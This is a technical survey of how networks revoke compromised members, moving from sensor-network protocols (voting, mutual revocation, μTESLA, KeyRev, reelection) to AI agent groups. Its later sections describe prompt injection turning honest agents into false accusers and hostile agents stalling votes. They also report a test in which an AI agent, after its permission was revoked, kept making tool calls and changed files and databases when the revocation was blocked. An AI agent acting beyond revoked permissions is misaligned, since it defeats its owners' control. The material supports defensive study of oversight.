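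If there is a base station, the accuser can send it a message with a MAC, and the base station checks that the accuser is entitled to accuse that node and informs the others. Without a base station, the accuser needs a signature that everyone can verify. Signing uses a lot of energy on a small node, but Clulow and Moore point out that this hardly matters to a node that is about to leave. Every other node has to verify the signature.

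The table compares this with the 2005 voting protocol in a network of 10,000 nodes, using the assumptions above and 160-bit signatures with certificates.

| | Voting, t = 5 | Mutual revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest nodes that 4 captured neighbours can expel | None | 4 |
| Honest nodes that 5 captured neighbours can expel | Up to 20 | 5 |
| Honest nodes lost through one mistaken accusation | None | 2 |
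| Stored per node for revocation | About 7 MB | Less than 200 bytes |
| Radio frames per expulsion | About 20 near the accused, 1 across the network | 2 across the network |

Mutual revocation also works when nodes move, because an accuser does not need a fixed group of voters. But if several honest nodes accuse the same attacker at once, the network would lose them all. Moore and colleagues therefore have each accuser wait a random time and withdraw if it receives another accusation first. If two accusations still go out, the nodes accept only the one with the earlier timestamp.

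An attacker could misbehave openly to provoke many accusations and make the network waste energy sorting them out. Moore and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 nodes averaging 60 neighbours each. Two simultaneous accusations required about 50% more broadcasts and signature checks than one. Most further accusations added less, and the total stayed within a small multiple of the normal workload. The simulation measured only this workload, not whether nodes would accuse the right targets.

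Mutual revocation treats all nodes as equally valuable, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can use less important nodes to remove more important ones. In the network of 10,000 nodes described earlier, only about 20 can reach the base station directly. An attacker who captured 20 of their neighbours could sacrifice them to revoke those 20 nodes and cut off the rest of the network. Clulow and Moore say that a small sensor must not be able to revoke a base station, and suggest requiring more than one sacrifice to remove a more valuable member. Requiring multiple sacrifices brings back some of the coordination that mutual revocation was meant to avoid.

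Honest mistakes are a more common problem. In the earlier example of a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate, one check of 10,000 nodes flagged about 100 honest nodes and 9.5 compromised ones. If a different honest neighbour sacrificed itself to remove each of these, the network would lose about 209 honest nodes, counting both the accusers and the wrongly accused, or 22 for every compromised one removed. Moore and colleagues suggest that a node could add up its suspicions about a neighbour and act only when the total passes a limit. Clulow and Moore advise against sacrifice where the accuser has proof everyone can check, such as the conflicting signed location claims that expose a copied node.

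A milder version of mutual revocation reduces the loss from each mistake. *Zigzag*, by Chen, Patankar and colleagues, gives every node a trust score between 0 and 1, and an accusation lowers the scores of both nodes by the same amount. That amount is the product of the two scores and a severity β that the accuser chooses. If the accuser has a score of 0.8, the accused has 0.9 and β is 0.5, each loses 0.36. A trusted authority reviews the accusation later. If it agrees, the accuser gets its 0.36 back with a bonus. Otherwise, only the accused gets its 0.36 back. In a ten-node network, full mutual revocation over one mistake would remove a fifth of the nodes, whereas here both nodes can continue to do less critical work. But the method needs an authority that usually judges correctly, and a compromised node stays active while the review is pending.

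### When members weigh the cost themselves

Vehicles that exchange road warnings meet only briefly and belong to different people. In *Revocation Games in Ephemeral Networks*, Raya, Manshaei and colleagues (2008) used game theory to work out what self-interested members of such a network would do about an attacker. Each vehicle that detects false warnings can abstain and leave the problem to others, cast a vote, or sacrifice its current identity to remove the attacker's.

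The model measures losses in temporary identities, of which each vehicle has a limited supply. A vehicle loses 1 by making a sacrifice and a smaller amount, v, by voting. Every vehicle also loses something for as long as the attack continues. The vehicles act in turn, and each can see what the earlier ones did.

If an attack does the same total damage no matter when it ends, each vehicle waits for another to stop it, and only the last vehicles able to do so have a reason to act. When Raya and colleagues simulated this case, the vehicles revoked no attackers, because those that should have acted last had already driven out of range.

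If the damage grows by an amount δ with every turn, waiting has a price and vehicles act early. When r more votes are needed, a vehicle votes if enough others remain to supply them and

v + (r − 1)δ < 1.

The left side is the cost of voting plus the damage done while the other votes come in, and the right side is the cost of a sacrifice. With v = 0.02, δ = 0.1 and five votes needed, the left side is 0.42, so the vehicle votes. If δ is 0.3, the left side rises to 1.22, and voting is too slow. The vehicle then sacrifices its identity, unless so few others are left to act that waiting for the last of them to sacrifice its own would cost less.

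Raya and colleagues also calculated how many votes to require. Each additional vote gives the attacker more time, but if an expulsion needs n votes, M attackers working together can expel at most M/n honest vehicles. The sum n + M/n is smallest when n is the square root of M, so the best number of votes to require against nine attackers is three. If fewer vehicles than that can detect the attack, the number of votes required can't exceed the number of vehicles that can detect it.

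The resulting protocol, RevoGame, estimates these values before each decision. The researchers tested it in a simulation of 303 vehicles in Manhattan, averaging the results over 50 runs. Attackers made up 5% to 30% of the vehicles, and 80% of honest vehicles could detect them. RevoGame removed attackers about as well as a rule of always sacrificing, and expelled far fewer honest vehicles. Requiring a fixed five votes was slower and protected honest vehicles better when attackers were few, but the burden it imposed rose quickly as the share of attackers grew.

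Most of the time, RevoGame required only one vote. A single vehicle could then expel another without giving anything up, which the earlier protocols tried to prevent. Raya and colleagues could allow this because their expulsions are local and temporary, and the authority that issues identities makes the final decision. They also had to assume a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 messages, after finding that at one in 100, many honest vehicles could be expelled. At one message every 300 milliseconds, even the lower rate produces one false alarm for every 50 minutes that two vehicles are in range. The results therefore do not support permanent expulsion by a single vote. Raya and colleagues also left open how well RevoGame would withstand attackers who plan their votes and sacrifices to exploit it.

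### Votes among AI agents

Voting protects a network only to the extent that the voters fail independently. Suppose that each of two AI agents wrongly accuses 5% of honest members. If their errors are independent, both accuse the same honest member 0.25% of the time. For two voters with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

a formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. With ρ = 0.36, the rate of joint false accusations rises to about 2%, eight times as high.

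Language models' errors are often correlated to this degree. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing the voters with better models may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones more alike.

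Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated errors affect a majority vote. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors, ρ, was 0.39. Under a standard formula, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges, the nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding any number of similar judges could not raise this above 2.6.

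The majority of the nine judges was right on 72% of 1,000 items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had erred independently, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, and when they were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. The items were difficult and people often disagree on them, so the judges may do better on clearer questions.

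*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results on a test with definite answers. A majority vote among 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting does not identify which models are right. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

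Using models from different companies helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one method of reading the verdicts, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

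How often all models fail together depends on the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 17 models all failed on the same 5.2% of problems in a mathematics test, while each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models that tried it. Neither test involved identifying a compromised agent, so the correlation between models' failures on that task is unknown. An owner would have to measure it before choosing a threshold.

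Deliberate attacks can make errors far more correlated than they are in these figures. In the meeting-room experiment by Zhan and colleagues, every model that read the corrupted calendar entry adopted it. An attacker has to capture t nodes to gather t votes in a sensor network, but if t agents read a shared record that falsely describes another agent as hostile, that one piece of text could produce all t votes. The vote would satisfy soundness even though the attacker had not taken over any voter's keys.

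Weighting votes by confidence does not solve this. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticises an earlier method for relying on the confidence that agents report, since a hostile agent can claim to be certain. Its own method has the receiving agents calculate confidence instead, but honest models can still share a wrong answer and be confident in it. In a small test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models gave wrong answers to six of 46 science questions, and models from two companies were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

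AI agents can also fail to reach a decision at all. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a number that one of them had proposed, with nothing at stake. The agents used small models with 8 or 14 billion parameters and had 50 rounds to agree. Without any hostile members, they succeeded in 41.6% of 600 runs. The rate fell from 46.6% for groups of four to 33.3% for groups of 16. With the larger model, merely warning the agents that hostile members might be present reduced success from 75.4% to 59.1%.

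Adding hostile agents to a group of eight honest ones made agreement even less likely. The hostile agents mostly prevented any decision and rarely got the group to accept an invalid number. In a revocation vote, preventing a decision would be enough to keep a compromised agent in the network. Stronger models may do better, but a network does not need language models to run the vote. In the 2005 protocol, an ordinary program counts the votes and enforces the deadline, so an AI agent would only have to decide whether to vote.

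Other researchers replace the yes-or-no vote with scores. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) presents a system in which evaluators score every agent's answer. The system was 71% accurate, compared with 64% when two-thirds of agents had to accept a leader's proposal and 50% when a majority was enough. The two lower figures depend on an assumption about which answers each rule would accept. All three measure the quality of answers, so they do not show that scoring would identify a hostile agent.

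A threshold also has to exceed the number of compromised voters, which can change. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that classical methods for tolerating faulty members assume their number is fixed and known, while a harmful prompt can spread from agent to agent. A threshold of five that is safe when a vote begins might be unsafe by the time it ends.

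### What an AI agent sacrifices

A sensor node that sacrifices itself is gone until someone replaces it, but an AI agent can often return within seconds because its owner or a supervising program can restart it with new credentials. If getting a new identity takes no money or effort, a hostile agent loses nothing by sacrificing itself and can do so repeatedly.

The vehicle model also lets vehicles renew their identities, but only from a limited supply and at certain times. An owner could similarly restore some of the penalty for accusing by requiring a person's approval, or a fixed delay, before an agent that has sacrificed itself may rejoin. The same rule has to apply to the accused. If both agents return after 15 minutes, a hostile agent can keep about one honest agent out at a time. If the accuser returns after 15 minutes but the accused has to wait for a person's approval, a hostile agent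 could remove up to 96 honest agents in a day.

Even an expensive identity does not deter an attacker who uses prompt injection. The attacker can mislead an honest agent into accusing another honest agent, which makes the owner lose both without any loss to the attacker. In a sensor network, the attacker at least has to put effort into capturing each node it sacrifices. Mutual revocation therefore makes sense for AI agents only if the main threat is an attacker who controls a limited number of agents and cannot influence what honest agents read.

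Agents are also less interchangeable than sensor nodes. HearthNet has four agents, and its root agent plans the work of the others. If the agent on the phone accused the root agent by mistake, mutual revocation would remove half the system and leave the rest without a planner. In a group this small, a temporary suspension that the owner can review is safer than permanent expulsion by vote or mutual revocation, as long as the owner is usually reachable.

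## Delivering a revocation and replacing the keys

A decision to expel a node has no effect until the nodes that trust that node receive the order. The order may come from the base station or, after a vote, from the node's neighbours. Nodes must relay the order to the far edge of the network, and each one must be able to verify that it is genuine.

### The signed list

In the scheme by Eschenauer and Gligor, the revocation order lists the keys on the expelled node's ring, because the other nodes don't know which keys it held. An identifier for one of 100,000 keys takes 17 bits, so a list of 250 keys takes 531 bytes, or seven secured 802.15.4 frames.

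To let the nodes check the list without public-key signatures, the base station creates a new signing key for each revocation. It sends this key to each node separately, encrypted with a key that only the two share, and then broadcasts the list. In a network of 10,000 nodes, it must therefore send 9,999 individual messages before each broadcast. If it waits an average of 50 milliseconds for a neighbour to wake each time, sending them takes over eight minutes. Each of the 20 nodes nearest the base station relays about 500 of these messages, which uses 1.3 J, or 2% of a TelosB's daily energy. The nodes can spare that much energy for an occasional revocation, but sending the keys is slow.

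If the owner loads the signing key into all nodes in advance, an attacker who captures any node can forge revocations, as *An Efficient Scheme for Removing Compromised Sensor Nodes from Wireless Sensor Networks* (Wang, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2007) points out. Using a new key for each revocation reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If the key is symmetric, an undetected compromised node also receives it and can sign a false revocation list.

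Deleting the listed keys also breaks some links between honest nodes, but many deletions break none. In Eschenauer and Gligor's simulation of 1,000 nodes with a pool of 10,000 keys, half of the keys protected no link and 30% protected only one.

### Authenticating a broadcast without signatures

Perrig, Szewczyk and colleagues (2002), in *SPINS*, avoid the individual messages with a protocol called μTESLA. Since any node that can check an ordinary MAC can also forge one, the base station makes the tag with a key that nobody else has yet, and publishes the key later:

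1. The base station creates a hash chain of keys, in which each key is the hash of the next, and gives every node the first one, K₀.
2. It divides time into intervals and assigns one key to each. An order sent in interval 1 carries a tag made with K₁.
3. A node that receives the order checks its clock to make sure that the base station has not yet published K₁, and stores the order.
4. Two intervals later, the base station broadcasts K₁. The node confirms that the hash of K₁ is K₀, uses K₁ to check the tag, and carries out the order.

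If the node misses the broadcast of K₁, it can wait for K₂ and hash it once to get K₁. Losing the order itself is more serious, because the base station has to send it again.

The clock check is essential because anyone can forge a tag once the key is public. Clocks only have to agree loosely, but each node needs an upper bound on its own clock's error. A clock that runs slow by 40 parts per million is 3.5 seconds behind after a day. A node that doesn't allow for this may accept an order forged with a key the base station has just published. To correct its clock, a node sends the base station a random number and gets back the time with a tag made from their shared key.

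The base station must also keep each key secret for longer than an order takes to arrive. With 30 hops and nodes that wake every 100 milliseconds, an order can take three seconds to cross the network. This delay lengthens the exposure window.

Perrig and colleagues built μTESLA for a node with 512 bytes of working memory and a 10 kbps radio. The protocol used 574 bytes of program memory and 120 bytes of working memory, and checking the stored messages took at most 17.8 milliseconds. The tag is 8 bytes, compared with 40 for the signatures described earlier.

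Storage was the tightest limit. The node had room for four messages and reserved three of those slots for key broadcasts. The 531-byte list of key identifiers was larger than the node's entire working memory. An attacker can also fill the space with forged orders, because a node cannot recognise them as false until the key arrives. A Telos has more memory, at 10 KB, but is vulnerable to the same attack.

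Whether μTESLA saves energy depends on how often the base station publishes keys. A node's neighbours check for packets every 100 milliseconds, so the node has to repeat a packet for that long to reach them all, which takes about 5 mJ. If every node passed on a separate key broadcast every ten seconds, each would use about 44 J a day, most of the 55 J that a TelosB has. Verifying a public-key signature takes 19 mJ, so signatures would use far less energy for one revocation a month. Perrig and colleagues avoid most of μTESLA's extra energy use by putting the keys into the routing messages that their network broadcasts anyway.

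Signatures also work better for nodes that sleep or lose contact for longer periods, because a node can check a signed order whenever it arrives, even if a neighbour has stored it for a week. With μTESLA, the node has to discard an order that arrives after its key is public, so the base station must send it again under a new key.

### Rekeying with a key tree

Deleting an expelled node's keys is not enough if all members also share a group key, for example to encrypt broadcasts. The base station then has to give everyone else a new group key. In a group of 1,024 members, encrypting the new key separately for each remaining member requires 1,023 encrypted copies.

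A key tree reduces this number. Each member has its own key and also shares one key with its nearest neighbour in the tree, another with a group of four, another with a group of eight, and so on up to the whole group. Jiang, Zhang and Du, in *A New Efficient Random Key Revocation Protocol for Wireless Sensor Networks*, work through an example with eight members. If an attacker captures member 5, the base station has to replace three keys:

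- The key shared by 5 and 6: the base station encrypts the new one with member 6's own key.
- The key shared by 5 to 8: it encrypts the new one twice, once for member 6 with the pair key it has just replaced, and once for 7 and 8 with the key those two share.
- The key shared by all eight: it again encrypts the new one twice, once for 6 to 8 with their new key, and once for 1 to 4 with the key they share.

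That makes five encrypted keys instead of seven. Doubling the group adds only two more, so a group of 1,024 needs 19 instead of 1,023. At 16 bytes each, the 19 keys take 304 bytes, or at least four secured 802.15.4 frames, compared with 205 frames for separate encryption. Each member stores 11 keys, or 176 bytes.

Jiang and colleagues also arrange successive versions of each key in a hash chain. A member can then check a new key by hashing it and comparing the result with the old one, so the update needs no signature.

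They use the tree only for cluster heads, which are better-equipped nodes that each manage a group of ordinary ones, and combine it with voting inside each group. In simulations with 1,000 to 5,000 nodes, Eschenauer and Gligor's signed list was the slowest of the three protocols tested, and its delay grew with the network. But it led to the fewest lost packets when 50 nodes were compromised. The simulated radio ran at 1 Mbps, four times the rate of 802.15.4, so delays on real small nodes would be longer.

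### Making old keys obsolete

KeyRev, a scheme by Wang and colleagues, makes an expelled node's old keys useless without removing them. The base station distributes a new session key at intervals, and two neighbours combine it with the key they already share to compute the keys that protect their messages. An expelled node does not have the new session key, so it cannot compute those keys.

The base station can broadcast the session key in a form that every node except the expelled ones can read. Before deployment, the owner chooses a secret polynomial h(x) for each session and gives node i the single value h(i). To expel node 2, the base station splits the session key K into two polynomials with p(x) + q(x) = K and broadcasts the number 2 together with

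P(x) = (x − 2)p(x) + h(x) and Q(x) = (x − 2)q(x) + h(x).

In a small example, K = 9, p(x) = 2 + x, q(x) = 7 − x and h(x) = 1 + x². The broadcast then contains P(x) = 2x² − 3 and Q(x) = 9x − 13. Node 3 holds h(3) = 10. It calculates P(3) = 15 and Q(3) = 14, subtracts 10 from each, divides by 3 − 2 and adds the results, 5 and 4, to recover K = 9. Node 2 holds h(2) = 5, and P(2) and Q(2) are also 5. Subtracting leaves zero, which node 2 would have to divide by 2 − 2, so it gets no information about K. A real network does the same arithmetic modulo a large prime.

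If the polynomials allow for up to t expelled nodes, the message takes at most (5t + 2) log₂ q bits, where q is now the prime. Wang and colleagues used t = 4 and 56-bit numbers, which gives 154 bytes, or two secured frames. But every later message has to list all the nodes expelled so far, since any node left off could compute the new key. The limit t therefore applies to the whole life of the network. Allowing for 50 expulsions takes 1,764 bytes, or 23 frames, per session. Each node also stores one 7-byte value per session. With hourly sessions, a year of these values takes 61 KB, more than the program memory of a Telos.

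Wang and colleagues simulated expelling one node with KeyRev, with the signed list, and with a location-based scheme that sends the order separately to four areas.

| | Time, 100 nodes | Time, 1,000 nodes | Energy per node, 100 nodes | Energy per node, 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed list | 49.63 s | 496.06 s | 0.71 J | 7.14 J |
| Location-based orders | 1.02 s | 4.04 s | 0.19 J | 0.29 J |
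| KeyRev | 0.59 s | 0.62 s | 0.01 J | 0.01 J |

These figures overstate KeyRev's energy advantage. The 7.14 J for the signed list is the energy a simulated node uses to listen at 14.4 milliwatts for 496 seconds, so nodes that slept between messages would use much less. In the simulation, the base station could reach every node directly and no packets collided.

The assumption that the base station reaches every node directly matters even more when KeyRev is compared with voting. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2005 voting protocol takes at least ten times as long as KeyRev in the larger network, if votes travel five hops. They conclude that central revocation can be faster, contrary to what Chan and colleagues had argued, though they acknowledge that voting might be faster in the 100-node network, where votes needed only one hop. But in a forest where most nodes are many hops from the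 base station, KeyRev's message also has to travel from node to node.

Another weakness of KeyRev is that every remaining member knows the session key. One undetected compromised node can pass it to the attacker, who can combine it with the keys of expelled nodes. The expelled nodes still could not rejoin under their own names, because the other nodes keep a list of expelled members and reject them. But with random key rings, the attacker could again read every link that relies on one of the expelled nodes' old keys. Deleting those keys as well would prevent this, but would require the longer list.

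### Recovering missed keys

With a key tree, a member that misses one update may be unable to read the next, because the base station may encrypt the next update with a key sent in the missed one. The member then has to request the missing keys, and in a large network many such requests could overload the nodes around the base station.

Self-healing key distribution lets a node recover missed keys from later broadcasts. KeyRev takes its polynomials from a self-healing scheme that Liu, Ning and Sun published in 2003. That scheme also splits each session key into two parts, but every broadcast contains the first part of every session key so far and the second part of the current and all future keys. If a node receives broadcasts 3 and 7 but misses those in between, it can combine the second parts of keys 4, 5 and 6 from broadcast 3 with the first parts from broadcast 7, and so recover all three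 keys without sending anything.

The broadcasts are much longer as a result. If each part takes as much space as in KeyRev with t = 4, a broadcast covering 20 sessions takes over 1,300 bytes, or 17 frames instead of two. KeyRev sends only the parts for the current session, so a node that misses a broadcast can rejoin at the next session but cannot recover the missed key.

*Self-healing group key distribution with time-limited node revocation for wireless sensor networks* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2007) combines self-healing with new keys that nodes can authenticate without a separate signature. Like the other self-healing schemes, this one is useful when a node has stored encrypted messages to read later. It does not shorten the exposure window, since a node can't act on a revocation before it receives a broadcast.

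### If the attacker can block the order

All these methods depend on the revocation order reaching the nodes. In their 2005 protocol, Chan and colleagues explicitly assume that captured nodes may refuse to forward messages, but that the attacker cannot jam or significantly delay transmissions between honest neighbours, or split the network. They recognise that this may seem a strong assumption, but argue that no revocation protocol, central or distributed, could work without it. An attacker who could always keep the order out of some part of the network could remain active there.

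Without the assumption, completeness can fail at two points. If the attacker jams the area around a compromised node, the node's neighbours may not receive one another's votes before their timers expire, and the session fails even though t of them detected the misbehaviour. If the vote succeeds but the attacker blocks the final hash, nodes that never receive it keep their keys, and the compromised node or a copy of it can continue to work with them. For the same reasons, an expulsion is no longer guaranteed to finish within a fixed time or to take effect everywhere.

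An attacker who blocks messages can stop the protocol from removing a compromised node, but still needs t votes to expel an honest one. The attacker cannot make votes fail forever, because once a node's neighbours have used up all their voting sessions against it, they stop communicating with it until the base station supplies more.

The assumption is more reasonable for some attacks than for others. In a dense network, captured nodes alone can rarely stop an order, because flooding, in which every node repeats the message once, carries it along many routes. If the attacker has captured 5% of nodes at random, the chance that all 40 neighbours of a given node are among them is negligible. But one captured node can cut off a group whose only route runs through it. Jamming is harder to rule out, and Perrig and colleagues say an attacker can always do it with a strong enough signal.

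Chan and colleagues suggest that flooding may be acceptable because revocations are rare. At 5 mJ per node, flooding a one-frame order ten times would use 0.1% of a TelosB's daily energy. Repeating the order over several days would therefore use little energy and defeat a jammer that works only for short periods, though not one that stays on.

### After the order arrives

A node may carry out the order correctly and still leave the attacker with usable keys, because the signed list includes the keys on the expelled node's ring but not the path keys it relayed for others. In the network of 10,000 nodes with random key rings, about half of all neighbouring pairs share no key. If each such pair sets up a path key, an average node relays, and can read, at least ten of them. To replace these keys, nodes would have to remember which others had relayed each one.

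Path keys that end at the expelled node cause a different problem. Moore and colleagues found that nodes holding one may keep trusting the expelled node after a vote. KeyRev solves this because a path key, like any other key, is useless without the current session key.

Sleeping and isolated nodes remain exposed for longer. In KeyRev, a node that misses the new session key can no longer communicate with nodes that have it, so it does not endanger them. But if a whole group misses the broadcast, its members still share the old session key and continue to accept the expelled node if it is among them.

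The base station may also wrongly treat an expulsion as complete. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this with tool gateways, which check an AI agent's permission before letting it use a tool. Two receivers stored each revocation, and each receiver passed it on to four gateways. When the researchers blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways, that receiver still stored and acknowledged the revocation. But in each of 30 trials, its gateways let through 112 of 225 calls made with the revoked permission. With the connection working, the gateways let through none.

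The proportion reflects how the researchers divided the calls between gateways, so it does not show how common such failures are. In another test, an AI agent chose its own actions after its permission had been revoked. The gateways refused all 31 of its later calls when the revocation was delivered normally, but allowed 344 when delivery was blocked. Those 344 calls made 145 changes to files and databases.

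Liu and colleagues therefore count a revocation as complete only if every gateway on a fixed list confirms applying it and independent checks find no forbidden actions during a set period. In a sensor network, separate confirmations from 10,000 nodes would use about as much energy near the base station as the individual signing keys did. Combining them on the way, as in collective attestation, would use less. The owner would learn from a missing confirmation that a node might still trust the expelled one, but this would not help the owner reach that node. Only credentials that expire without a message avoid this problem.

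### Compact revocation lists

Web browsers also need a list of credentials to reject, but theirs is far longer. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, the certificate revocation lists for the web take up about 300 MB. Firefox downloads a compressed version instead, which uses a data structure called a clubcard.

*Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) describes clubcards, which record revoked certificates in two parts. The first is a filter that marks every revoked certificate as revoked, but also marks a small share of valid ones. Because Mozilla has a record of the certificates in use, it can find these errors in advance and correct them in the second part, a table. Clubcards also handle each certificate issuer separately, which saves space because some issuers revoke far more often than others.

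In November 2024, this compressed the revocation status of over 900 million certificates, more than 8 million of them revoked, to 6.7 MB. Updates every six hours averaged 26.8 kB. The full list was 21% smaller than the minimum earlier researchers had calculated, because they had assumed that revocations were spread evenly at random. Firefox now downloads an average of about 300 kB a day, including a new 4 MB list every 45 days.

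*V'CER* (2022), which studies certificate checks in networks with limited resources, gives a median size of 51 KB for an ordinary revocation list, and a size of about 2 KB for a compressed update when 0.056% of certificates change. The table compares these sizes with those of the orders described above. It uses two data rates, the 75 kbps that de Meulenaer and colleagues measured for application data over one hop, and the 1,125 bytes per hour that a LoRaWAN sender can transmit at the slowest setting with a 1% limit on transmission time.

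| | Size | Time over one 802.15.4 hop | Transmission allowance used on slow LoRaWAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary web lists | 300 MB | 9 hours | 30 years |
| Full clubcard, 2024 | 6.7 MB | 12 minutes | 8 months |
| Six-hour clubcard update, 2024 | 26.8 kB | 3 seconds | 24 hours |
| Compressed update in *V'CER* | 2 KB | 0.2 seconds | 1.8 hours |
| Signed list of 250 keys | 531 bytes | 0.06 seconds | 28 minutes |
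| Key-tree update, 1,024 members | 304 bytes | 0.03 seconds | 16 minutes |
| KeyRev message, t = 4 | 154 bytes | 0.02 seconds | 8 minutes |

A slow LoRaWAN link could not keep up with the clubcard updates, since each would take a day to send and a new one would arrive every six hours. Over 802.15.4, receiving and forwarding the full list once would use about 82 J, as much as a TelosB normally uses in a day and a half. The list would also need more than four times the program memory of the largest nRF54L15.

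A sensor network would not need such a long list, and compressing a short one would save little. Encoding which r of n members have been revoked takes at least about r log₂(n/r) + 1.44r bits, if the revoked members are a random selection and r is much smaller than n. For 100 revoked nodes out of 10,000, that is 101 bytes. A plain list of two-byte node numbers takes 200 bytes, so even perfect compression would save only one frame out of three. Announcing a single new revocation takes two bytes plus a tag or signature, and most of the energy goes into waking the neighbours. Lists of node numbers also work only if nodes can verify each other's identity, which ordinary random key rings do not allow.

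Nodes could instead ask an online service whether each certificate has been revoked, but *V'CER* rejects this for constrained networks because the check needs a fast, reliable connection and each response takes about 4 KB. *Reliable and Decentralized Certificate Revocation via DNS* (2025) proposes storing revoked certificate numbers in signed records in DNS, the internet's address directory. This reduces dependence on a few large companies, but an offline device still cannot look anything up.

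For an AI agent on a mains-powered computer with broadband, 300 kB a day is negligible, and so is the storage. Such an agent can keep a complete list and check it without a connection, though the list will lack any revocations issued since the agent went offline. The battery-powered devices it controls still need short orders.

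## Membership that lapses unless it is renewed

An order to expel a compromised node has to reach every node that trusts it, so lost messages can leave the compromised node in the network. If membership expires by itself, the network can expel a node by declining to renew it, without sending an order. However, lost messages can then cause an honest node to be expelled.

Moore and colleagues applied this idea to sensor networks and called it reelection. When nodes vote to expel a member, the honest nodes do all the work, and compromised ones can refuse to take part. With reelection, honest nodes do some work every period to stay in the network, but removing a compromised node takes no messages.

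### Reelection by neighbours

A node needs a fresh access token for each period, and only its neighbours can supply it. Before deployment, the owner creates a hash chain of tokens for node A, numbered a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. The owner then splits each token into shares, any k of which can rebuild it, and gives one share to each node that may vote on A. In period 3, for example, A renews its membership as follows:

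1. A asks its neighbours for their shares of a₃.
2. Each neighbour that still trusts A sends its share.
3. Once A has k shares, it rebuilds a₃ and broadcasts it with a₀ and the Merkle-tree hashes that prove a₀ belongs to A.
4. The neighbours hash a₃ three times. If the result is a₀, they deal with A for the rest of the period.

A neighbour that no longer trusts A deletes its shares of A's tokens for all future periods. When fewer than k neighbours have shares left, A can't rebuild another token. An attacker who later captures the other neighbours can't bring A back, because their shares no longer exist. Any copies of A elsewhere need the same tokens, so they lapse too. A neighbour can impose a milder punishment by deleting its shares for only a few periods.

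Suppose 20 neighbours hold shares and A needs k = 16 of them. Five captured neighbours can then expel an honest A by withholding their shares, as five could in the voting example with a threshold of five. With k lowered to 11, expelling A takes ten captured neighbours, but 11, instead of 16, can then keep a compromised node in the network whatever the honest ones do.

Deleting every future share also brings back the problem of votes that never expire. If one neighbour a month deletes its shares of A by mistake, A loses its membership after about five months at k = 16. Neighbours whose batteries run out have the same effect. If neighbours delete only the shares for a limited period, mistakes do no lasting damage, but flat batteries still do.

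### When reelection costs less than voting

For v voters and T periods, a node stores 2vT values, which are its shares of other nodes' tokens and the hashes for checking the shares it receives. Voting requires storing about (2 + log₂ v)vT values, because a node must also prove to others that each vote is genuine. With 4,700 voters, that is about 14 values per voter per period instead of two.

However, Moore and colleagues note that reelection may need more and shorter periods, since an expelled node stays in until the current period ends. A year of daily periods takes 292 KB with 20 voters and 20-byte values. This fits on an nRF54L15, but a Telos could hold only two months' worth, even with nothing else in its program memory. Shares for all 4,700 possible voters would take 69 MB. Moore and colleagues suggest choosing the voters after deployment instead, which is safe only if an attacker can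 overhear little of the set-up.

Reelection uses energy whether or not any node misbehaves. In every period, a node sends two broadcasts and about k replies to its neighbours. With k = 16 and the TelosB energy figures given earlier, this uses about 51 mJ if each message fits into one frame. A daily round would use 0.1% of the node's energy and an hourly one 2%.

Voting uses energy only when someone casts a vote. In the network of 10,000 nodes, expelling one node takes roughly 150 J if about 1,000 nodes relay the votes and all 10,000 relay the result. A round of reelection takes about 510 J. With daily rounds, reelection uses less energy than voting only if the network expels more than about three nodes a day. Few networks expel nodes that quickly, but an attacker can also make voting use more energy by starting votes that fail.

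### Buddy lists

Moore and colleagues also designed a simpler version for nodes that lack the resources to store and combine shares. Each node regularly broadcasts a buddy list, which names the neighbours it trusts. The other nodes compare the lists they receive and ignore any neighbour that appears on too few of them.

The lists need no preloaded shares. A node authenticates its list with a key from its own hash chain and reveals that key in the next period, much as a base station does in μTESLA. With two-byte identities and an eight-byte tag, a list of 20 neighbours takes about 72 bytes and fits into one secured 802.15.4 frame. Because neighbours can check a list only after the key arrives, a node that loses their trust just after they send their lists can remain a member for almost two periods.

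Each node decides how much support a neighbour needs. A cautious node might drop a neighbour as soon as one other node leaves it off a buddy list, while a more tolerant one might require only two supporters. Moore and colleagues suggest mixing the two, so that the network runs well in normal times and still works under attack. However, a single captured node can make cautious nodes drop an honest neighbour, and two captured nodes can stop tolerant nodes from dropping a third. Moore and colleagues expect buddy lists to work less well if many nodes move or the network is uneven.

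The table compares the three methods in the network of 10,000 nodes, with 20 voting neighbours and daily renewal for a year.

| | Voting, t = 5 | Reelection, k = 16 | Buddy lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored per node | About 7 MB for six sessions | 292 KB | About 2 KB |
| Energy per node to send one round | None | 51 mJ | 5 mJ |
| Messages to expel a node | About 20 frames near the accused, 1 across the network | None | None |
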